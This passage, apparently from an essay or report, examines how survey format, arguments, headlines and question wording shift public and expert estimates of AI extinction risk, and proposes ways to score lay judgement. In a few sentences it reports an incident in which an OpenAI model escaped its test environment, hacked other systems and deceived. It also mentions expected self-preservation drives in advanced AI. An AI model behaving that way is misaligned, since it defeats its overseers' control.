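This pattern would appear if people were good judges, because those who already know an argument learn little from hearing it again, but also if newcomers were gullible, because they have no objections ready. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with points raised against Soares, for instance that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to interpret human values. However, only two of the ten experts changed their answers. In Alexander's much larger sample, people with only a little familiarity moved by 0.8 points and the whole group by 0.5, a difference he did not consider meaningful.

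The audience had chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey. If people Soares didn't persuade were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise is too high. Soares also co-authored the study, so he helped measure the effect of his own talk.

Estimates rose at the Harvard event even though Kestin raised counterarguments during a 35-minute conversation with Soares. By contrast, most of the people who changed their estimates after reading counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey lowered them. At Harvard, Soares could reply to the counterarguments. A commenter on the AI Impacts post had suggested trying this by following each counterargument with a response. Perhaps the Harvard audience weighed the objections and the replies, or perhaps people tend to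 side with whoever speaks last.

### Headlines and campaign messages

News headlines also change people's answers, though they contain hardly any argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

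The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 7% and 6% of the scale's length. The long essays in Alexander's experiment raised concern by just under 6% of the length of his scale. The questions and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a few alarming headlines can shift people's views about as much as a careful essay.

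Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent evidence for it. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Whatever they had read, people in that experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. So the headlines changed beliefs about existential risk without much effect on other beliefs about AI, which is some evidence against the idea that alarming material makes people more worried about everything.

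Campaigners have tested which messages people find most compelling, but these tests do not measure judgement either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The study was for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

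The purpose was to find messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition. A parent might think the argument about extinction is sound and still choose the message about children, because it concerns their own family. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score of the extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and difficulty relating to unfamiliar dangers, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. People may also have thought the claims about extinction had less support. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can lower the score of a whole theme, as happened with mental health.

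More recent focus groups suggest that the kind of evidence matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The first script supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and it made the risk much more plausible to them.

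This looks like good judgement, because an actual incident is usually better evidence than a prediction from someone with a business interest. Participants were also sceptical of exaggerated promises about health, food and the economy in a pro-AI script. But the second script differed in other ways, such as admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction. The researchers also did not test a weak or invented incident, so a vivid but irrelevant story might have worked just as well.

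### Why some people reject the extinction statement

People's stated reasons show more directly how they judge. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of 342 Americans who disagreed with it, out of 1,101 who took part.

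The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems were more important. This is a reasonable objection to a statement about priorities, and someone can raise it while still taking the risk from AI seriously. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms. About 22% said AI was not a threat yet. That is a good reason to delay acting only if there will be enough time to act later, and few of the quoted comments addressed whether there would be. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably, but that is weak evidence of what later systems can do.

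Some of the reasons contained factual mistakes. About 9% said AI would remain under human control, often because they thought a program can only do what its programmers tell it. Developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, so this argument fails even if AI never causes a catastrophe. A further 5% said AI was not capable of harm, typically because it lacked consciousness or emotions, though it would need neither to cause harm.

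These comments do not show that people who reject the statement are worse judges than people who accept it. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of those who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. A fair comparison would score the reasons on both sides by the same standard. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may make up reasons after reaching a view, so correcting a mistake about programming might not change anyone's mind.

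### Two readings of the small shifts

On a harsh reading of these studies, people do not follow arguments about AI risk at all. They give a rough number, read something, and give another rough number that depends on the format, their mood and what they think the researcher wants. One participant in the AI Impacts survey rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. On this reading, people rated the music argument about as highly as the real ones because they barely read any of them.

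On a charitable reading, most people were right to change their estimates only slightly. They had already heard about AI from films, the news, their jobs and their own use of it, and a few more lines of text should not outweigh all that. A rise from 24% to 25.3% multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 1.07, which means people treated the argument as evidence that was 7% more likely to appear if the danger was real than if it was not. That does not seem too little for a summary of a familiar idea. Some of the decreases also make sense, since someone who expected a better argument might reasonably become less worried after reading a poor one.

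The charitable reading also fits the weak results for the control argument, which was about music. If a perfect judge should change their answer by one or two points after a real argument and not at all after the control, 45 people per argument are far too few to detect the difference. But the harsh reading fits equally well, since people who answered at random would also produce small average changes and a jumbled ranking.

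The public has also become more familiar with AI risk since most of these studies. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys that each asked about 300 Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction in the next century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* said that people outside the labs were hearing the warnings as a safety alarm. If the charitable reading is right, familiar arguments should now move people even less than they did in 2024, while new evidence could still move them a lot.

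### A study that could decide between them

To find out which reading is right, researchers would need strong and weak arguments that differ only in quality. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* criticises the common practice of choosing these arguments by asking a test group which ones it likes. This makes the test circular, because "strong" then just means "persuasive". Experts could rate the arguments instead, but they disagree about AI risk.

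Researchers can avoid much of this disagreement by taking a reasonable argument and deliberately weakening it. For example, the catastrophic-tools argument might cite evidence that AI helps people design dangerous viruses. The weakened version would have the same length, tone and conclusion but cite evidence that AI helps people design video games. People who disagree about the size of the risk could still agree that the second version is worse.

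The study should include arguments that AI is safe as well as arguments that it is dangerous. Otherwise, somebody who becomes more worried after reading anything about AI could look like somebody who responds to reasons. Counting each change towards the conclusion of the argument, researchers could then calculate

discrimination = average change after intact arguments − average change after damaged ones

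With 880 people in each of the four groups (intact and damaged, danger and safety), each side of this comparison would have 1,760, enough to detect a difference of about 1.4 points if the standard deviation is 15. Another 880 people could read something irrelevant, to show how much answers change anyway. That makes 4,400 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi had. Each group should read a variety of arguments, because a single pair might differ through an accident of wording. Differences between the arguments would add noise, so the study might need more than 4,400 people.

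All participants should use the same answer format and see their first estimate when they give their second, so that nobody changes it just because they forgot it. Researchers should also ask about the specific step the argument supports, such as whether AI makes dangerous viruses easier to design. A good argument might change someone's estimate for that step by 20 points but their estimate of extinction by only one.

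If the charitable reading is right, intact arguments will shift people's views a little and damaged ones hardly at all. The difference will be largest on the particular step and among people who have not heard the argument before. If the harsh reading is right, both versions will shift views about equally. If neither version has a measurable effect, the researchers could show people both side by side and ask which gives the better reason for its conclusion. People who can tell them apart should choose the intact version much more than half the time, even if neither changes their minds about AI.

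## How can answers be scored when experts disagree?

Experts would normally supply the answer key for a test of judgement, but their estimates of the risk from AI range from almost zero to almost certain. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers it effectively zero. When Field asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that AI will end up destroying humans, and another named the belief that catastrophe is impossible. If either expert wrote the answer key, people who agreed with the other would be marked wrong.

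### How far apart the experts are

The 5% median and 16.2% mean quoted earlier come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023, and 1,321 of the researchers answered this version of the extinction question. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

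Only 15% of the invited researchers responded, so critics have suggested that worried people were more likely to answer. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result, but an answer key taken from this survey would partly reflect people who had hardly considered the question.

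More recent surveys suggest expert opinion has changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said the same of faster progress. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

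Some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts could therefore agree on the risk in each scenario and still give very different overall estimates because they expect different rates of progress.

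Field surveyed 111 experts to look for other reasons they disagree. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

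Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. But the correlation between knowing the idea and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the differences in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted responded.

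Each expert also read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their views changed little, and Field found no significant difference between the readings, though only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading. Because experts' views also shift slightly after a short text, similar shifts among the public are weak evidence of incompetence.

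### Gaps between experts and the public

Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts similar questions in 2024. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups were much closer on regulation, and more than half of each worried that the government would not go far enough.

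The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds a third group, superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its results come from the two rounds of the institute's panel held between April and June 2026.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
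| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

All figures except those in the first row are medians. The public was less hopeful about AI than the experts but also thought a major accident or attack was less likely. Both answers make sense if people expect AI to progress more slowly, since slow progress would bring fewer benefits and fewer disasters. The gap is therefore not between a fearful public and calm experts.

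Experts and the public do not always disagree. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults for the year by which AI systems were 50% likely to be able to feel and perceive. The median answer in both groups was 2050. But 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers. An answer key could in principle mark the forecasts, but not the opinions about what to build, because two people with the same forecast can reasonably want different things.

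### Agreement with the expert majority

The simplest way to score answers is to count them as correct when they match the view of most experts. This works for questions that experts have settled, such as whether developers write a language model's behaviour line by line.

For extinction risk, the majority view depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues gave different researchers different versions. Among those asked about extinction or permanent loss of power from AI in general, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. Among those asked only about such outcomes caused by humans' inability to control AI, 51% did. An answer key based on the majority would therefore mark a citizen who answered "at least 10%" wrong on the first question and right on the second, even though the difference between 47% and 51% could easily be chance.

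Another option is to accept any answer within the range that most experts give. But if that range is 0% to 70%, nearly everyone would pass, including most of the Harvard audience before Soares spoke.

A better use of expert surveys is to test whether people know what the experts think. "What was the median estimate of extinction risk from AI among AI researchers in 2023?" has a correct answer even if the experts are wrong about the risk. Someone who believes that no AI researcher worries about extinction, or that nearly all of them expect it, is factually wrong. Such a question tests knowledge, but people need that knowledge to judge claims like "the experts agree".

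### Which experts should a layperson believe?

Perhaps a test could reward people for choosing the right expert instead of the right number. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how a layperson who cannot assess a subject directly could choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence the layperson could use. Each becomes harder to use when many leading experts work for AI companies.

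| Evidence | What a layperson can look at | Difficulty with company experts |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Who answers objections better | Some of the evidence concerns models that only the company can study |
| Agreement from other experts | How many support each side | Colleagues share employers, data and friends |
| Appraisals of the experts | Degrees, prizes and reputation | Companies hire many of the people with the best reputations |
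| Interests and biases | Who gains if people believe the claim | Employees' interests point in several directions |
| Track record | Whether past predictions came true | Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes |

Goldman pointed out that numbers count only to the extent that experts form their views independently. Suppose one expert already accepts a claim. A second expert's agreement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

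P(second agrees, if the claim is true) / P(second agrees, if the claim is false)

with both probabilities calculated given that the first expert accepts it. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, the odds double. Three such experts would multiply them by eight, provided that each made up their own mind. But if the second expert simply repeats the first, both probabilities are 100% and the odds stay the same, as they would with a thousand such followers.

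AI systems are an extreme example of agreement between sources that aren't independent. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on overlapping texts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or similar sources. A person who got answers near 10% from five chatbots might think the question was nearly settled, despite having learned little more than from asking one.

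Interests are also hard to interpret. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a warning that an Anthropic researcher gave after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. A layperson might find the researcher more credible because the warning could damage the employer. Or they might suspect that the warning advertises how powerful the company's products are, or helps bring about rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The resignation is a stronger sign of sincerity because the colleague gave up a job, but it doesn't show that the concerns are correct.

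The same difficulty applies to collective statements. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development. That number shows that worry within the industry extends beyond a few eccentrics. But it is weaker evidence than 1,100 separate investigations would be, because many signatories presumably work together and read the same research.

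Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic about laypeople in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Using climate change as the main example, Anderson argued that people with an ordinary education and web access can decide whom to trust. Anderson said they should check how much expertise a person has in the relevant field, from none up to leading its research. They should also look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, faked data or misleading quotations, and of irresponsible reasoning, such as avoiding peer review, repeating a claim without answering its critics or promoting crackpot theories. Finally, they should find out whether the experts who pass these checks agree.

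For climate change, this procedure gives a clear answer because the trustworthy experts largely agree. For extinction from AI, the last step fails even if the layperson does everything right. The earlier steps have problems too. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would remove many of the people who know the most advanced models best. Companies also publish much of their research on their own websites without peer review, so avoiding peer review is weaker evidence about a researcher's character than it would be in climate science. It also isn't obvious which field is relevant. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skills.

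The most useful of Anderson's criteria here is probably whether someone answers their critics, because it does not depend on who pays them. Test-takers could read an exchange and judge whether the expert answered the objection or changed the subject. Markers on both sides of the AI risk debate could often agree on the correct answer.

### Forecasts that have come true or failed

Another possible key is what actually happens. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

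(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability a person gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score for a set of questions is the average.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides an example. In a 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in time to match what happened in July 2025. Superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores were

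superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both groups did far worse than someone who answered 50% to every question would have. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes a newer version of the score, the Brier Index, which converts it to a percentage. Constant guesses of 50% earn 50%, and perfect foresight earns 100%. The index ranks people in the same order as the original score.

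The Brier score is popular because it rewards honesty. If a person believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*, they should expect to score

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is smallest when they say exactly what they believe, and the second does not depend on what they say. Exaggerating to sound decisive therefore makes their expected score worse.

In the tournament, members of the educated public were much less accurate than the other participants. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The public's low score is still evidence of poor forecasting, because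 anyone could have used those rules.

The institute's current panel will allow a more direct comparison, because all three groups answer the same questions about AI. One of those questions can almost be scored already. In April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. In May, before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic reached three hours and six minutes. The public's median forecast for the end of the year, three hours, was already too low, and the other two groups' forecasts were only slightly above that result.

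Accuracy on near-term forecasts doesn't show who is right about extinction. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups scored similarly on short-term questions, so those scores give little reason to prefer either estimate.

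Rare events are also hard to score. Suppose one person always gives a 5% chance, and another always gives 10%, to events that happen 5% of the time. The first person's average Brier score would be only 0.0025 better. A tester would need about 600 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would survive to score them.

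The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to deal with missing outcomes by asking people to predict its own panel's future opinion. In one question, forecasters gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This gives the question a definite answer, but that answer is about what the panel believes rather than whether artificial general intelligence exists. According to the discussion beneath the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised an earlier report after critics objected to how it had presented a prediction of this kind.

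### Consistency between a person's own answers

Some mistakes can be identified without knowing what will happen. A person who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 but only a 5% chance by 2100 has made a mistake, because the longer period includes the shorter one. It is also a mistake to rate an AI catastrophe as more likely than a catastrophe from any cause.

Conditional questions allow a stricter check. Suppose somebody says that rapid AI progress has a probability of 30%, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be

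0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

If they say 20%, at least one of the four answers must be wrong. A tester might allow a few points for rounding, but an overall estimate above 10% cannot be right, however likely one thinks rapid progress is.

Experts can look inconsistent as a group. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of every occupation being fully automatable until 2116. These seem to be nearly the same event. However, different researchers answered the two questions, so the result does not show that any individual researcher was inconsistent. A test for citizens would have to ask each person both questions, preferably far enough apart that they could not just copy their first answer.

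The main weakness of this key is that a person can be perfectly consistent and wrong. Someone who answers 0% to every question passes, and so does someone who always answers 99%. The key also partly tests arithmetic, so a voter who is bad with percentages might fail despite being good at telling which of two arguments is better.

### Finding a planted flaw

A tester can also write an argument with a deliberate mistake in it and ask people to say what is wrong. The tester knows what the mistake is, so they can score the answers without knowing whether AI is dangerous. This differs from the previous section's proposal to compare intact and damaged arguments, which measures whether people's beliefs change.

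For instance, a passage might contain the argument that extinction is more likely than not because most AI researchers gave it at least a 5% chance. The mistake is to confuse the share of researchers with the probability they gave. Another passage might contain the claim that AI is safe because inspectors caught nearly every known dangerous system. The mistake there is to ignore undiscovered systems. People who disagree completely about AI risk could agree that both are mistakes.

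*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs three common sceptical arguments, including one that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems and one about checkpoints for intervention. A tester could use these as realistic material, leaving some intact and introducing flaws into others.

As in the earlier proposal, the test should include intact and damaged arguments, both that AI is dangerous and that it is safe. People may look harder for mistakes in arguments whose conclusions they dislike, so researchers could calculate d' separately for each side. A person who scored 1.5 on one side and 0.2 on the other would have the skill but use it selectively.

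Testing whether people can spot bad logic has a weakness, because the important disagreements are mostly about premises. In Field's survey, 51% of experts agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Whether they will is an open question, and spotting bad logic can't settle it. People would also probably do better on the test than in everyday life because they would know to look for mistakes, as in the tests of spotting fakes.

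### Checking sources

Under the last key, people earn marks for how they investigate a claim, whatever they conclude. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, students and professional fact-checkers evaluate websites, and found that the fact-checkers soon left an unfamiliar site to see what others said about it. A tester could give people a browser and record whether they do the same.

The Anthropic researcher's warning would make a good task. A careful reader would try to find out who made the estimate, what period it covered and whether other researchers agreed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives some of the answers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a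 period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who noticed that the estimates differ in their time frames and conditions would deserve credit, even if their own estimate was poor.

People with good habits can still reach bad conclusions. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, visiting more websites had no detectable effect on whether people caught a chatbot's mistakes. If a test rewarded opening more pages, people could raise their scores by clicking more. Marks should depend on whether people found the information that mattered, which testers would have to identify in advance. The task would also need regular updates, as AI literacy tests do.

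### What a test could score now

A test could already score whether people recognise false factual claims about AI, know roughly what experts believe, avoid contradicting themselves, find planted mistakes and trace a claim to its source. It could also score forecasts about the next year or two if it included enough forecasting questions. No test can yet score whether a person's estimate of extinction risk is right, or whether they give the right weight to a disputed premise, such as that AI systems will develop self-preservation drives.

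These scores should stay separate until someone shows that they measure the same thing. A study could give all the tasks to the same thousand people and see whether those who find planted mistakes are also better at forecasting and checking sources. If they are, a short test of one skill might serve as a rough measure of the others. Otherwise, a single "AI judgement score" would mostly reflect how many questions of each kind the test included. In either case, a government reporting the results should not count a citizen as a poor judge just for being more or less worried than the median AI researcher.

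## How much do poll results depend on wording, format and who is answering?

Opinion polls about AI measure what people think, for example about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, so no answer is wrong. But some people answer questions they have never thought about. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. The more of them a poll contains, the more its result can depend on wording, question order and the answers offered.

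### Answers that change between interviews

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

Converse proposed that the public consists of people with a fixed opinion and people who answer at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, half of the others will repeat their answer by luck, so

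s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20

which gives s = 0.3. On this model, seven people in ten have no real opinion on a typical issue.

Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. They would have agreed less if the 13 in 20 were the result of people gradually changing their minds. On one abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, the model fitted the data almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less well, perhaps because a small third group had really changed their minds. People who had brought up a subject unprompted also gave much more stable answers about it. Converse called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public", and none of the eight he examined included a clear majority of voters.

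Christopher Achen and others replied that the questions were at fault, because a person with a steady view may take different sides on a vague question on different days. Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) offered a third explanation, that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues and answer from whichever reasons come to mind at the time. Their *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987) had already found some evidence for this in interviews where Americans described what they were thinking as they answered questions on three domestic issues. On an average issue, about 40% gave reasons on both sides within one interview, and about two-thirds did so over two interviews a month apart.

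This explanation also accounts for the effects of question order. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. They may have had real opinions about both communism and fairness, but no single percentage could represent those opinions.

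Researchers still disagree about how many people have no view. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, accepts later evidence that people look much more consistent when researchers average their answers to many questions. Part of that increase comes from the averaging itself. If 13 in 20 people repeat their answer to an evenly divided question, the correlation between the two interviews is .30. By the earlier formula for lengthening a test, the average of ten such questions would have a correlation of .81. But the correlation would also be .81 if three in ten people had a fixed view that decided all ten answers and the rest answered every question at random, because the random answers would largely cancel out. Ten questions about AI regulation therefore measure opinion better than one does, but the higher correlation doesn't show that most people have an opinion.

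People's ratings of AI outputs and requests are similarly unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two sets of ratings of the kind that developers use to train models. In one set, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other set, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, though 71% were within 15 points.

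### Three polls on one California bill

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write plans for preventing mass casualties and similar damage. According to The American Prospect, it covered only developers who spent over $100 million on training, more than the estimated cost of any known model at the time. The governor vetoed it that September.

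Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both had polls. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reports one that the California Chamber of Commerce used against the bill. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had run its own a month earlier, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports the results. After critics objected to the AI Policy Institute's polling, its director wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results of that poll.

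| Poll | Phrases in the question | Arguments | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | "conduct safety tests", "catastrophic harm" | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | "small startup companies", "tens of millions of dollars in fines", "state bureaucrats" | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| Joint question with Ball, September | "safety protocols", "conducting audits", "open-source AI" | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

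Opposition was 26 points higher in the Chamber's poll than in the July poll. The published margins of error are 5.2 points for July and 3.1 for the Chamber's poll, so the margin for the difference between them is

√(5.2² + 3.1²) ≈ 6 points

The gap is more than four times that. A real change in opinion is also unlikely to explain it, because the institute's other polls found 65% support in early August and 70% later that month. The choice of respondents doesn't explain much either, because the Chamber's poll and the joint poll in September both covered likely voters.

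Wording and order are the most plausible causes. Just before the question on the bill, the Chamber's respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years (the state had about 18 million jobs at the time). They then read that the bill could drive companies and jobs away. They read nothing about catastrophic harm or the $100 million threshold.

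Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "push poll" question about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill. Either way, the people who answered "oppose" may have judged well, because a law that fined small startups tens of millions of dollars for disobeying bureaucrats would be bad, and they had no other information about this one. If the two samples were otherwise alike, at least 31% of Californians would have supported the bill under the July description but not under the Chamber's. Some of them would have had no real opinion and others would have responded sensibly to a different proposal, but the polls provide no way to tell the two groups apart.

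The July poll contains signs of non-attitudes. When asked how their state representatives should vote on the bill, 47% of respondents said for it, 15% said against it, and 38% were not sure. Another question asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. The results for that question list no "not sure" answer, and 60% chose "just right". Many people who did not know whether the bill should pass must have picked an answer about its strictness, and "just right" is an easy choice for someone with no view.

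Results varied even among the joint questions. Support for the bill fell from 62% to 54% when respondents chose between longer arguments from each side, and to 48% when they also saw who was on each side, such as Elon Musk in favour and Nancy Pelosi against. Opposition rose from 25% to 28% and then 33%. Supporters outnumbered opponents in all three versions, but were a majority only in the first two.

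Some results look contradictory because the questions differed. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said the federal government was the best level for AI safety policy, and 25% said the state. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only federal rules. Someone who prefers a federal law may reasonably want a state law in the meantime. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a later national poll, offered this option, and half of voters chose it. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

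Separate polls differ in timing, respondents and answer options as well as wording, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much wording matters. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people different wordings. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used random assignment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a study of 2,142 Americans, and found that a positive message about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation. Everyone answered the same question about regulation, so the message must have caused the difference.

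### What wording does not change

Opinion about AI in general is less sensitive to wording than opinion about one unfamiliar bill. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026, all of which found more negative than positive views, though the size of the gap varied a good deal. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Quinnipiac's, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse.

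The middle answer explains part of the difference, since 37% of Pew's respondents chose it. Without those respondents, 85% of the remaining answers in Pew's survey were negative, compared with 62% in Quinnipiac's. The rest of the gap may exist because Pew asked whether people felt concerned or excited, while Quinnipiac asked whether they expected harm or good. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel uneasy about it.

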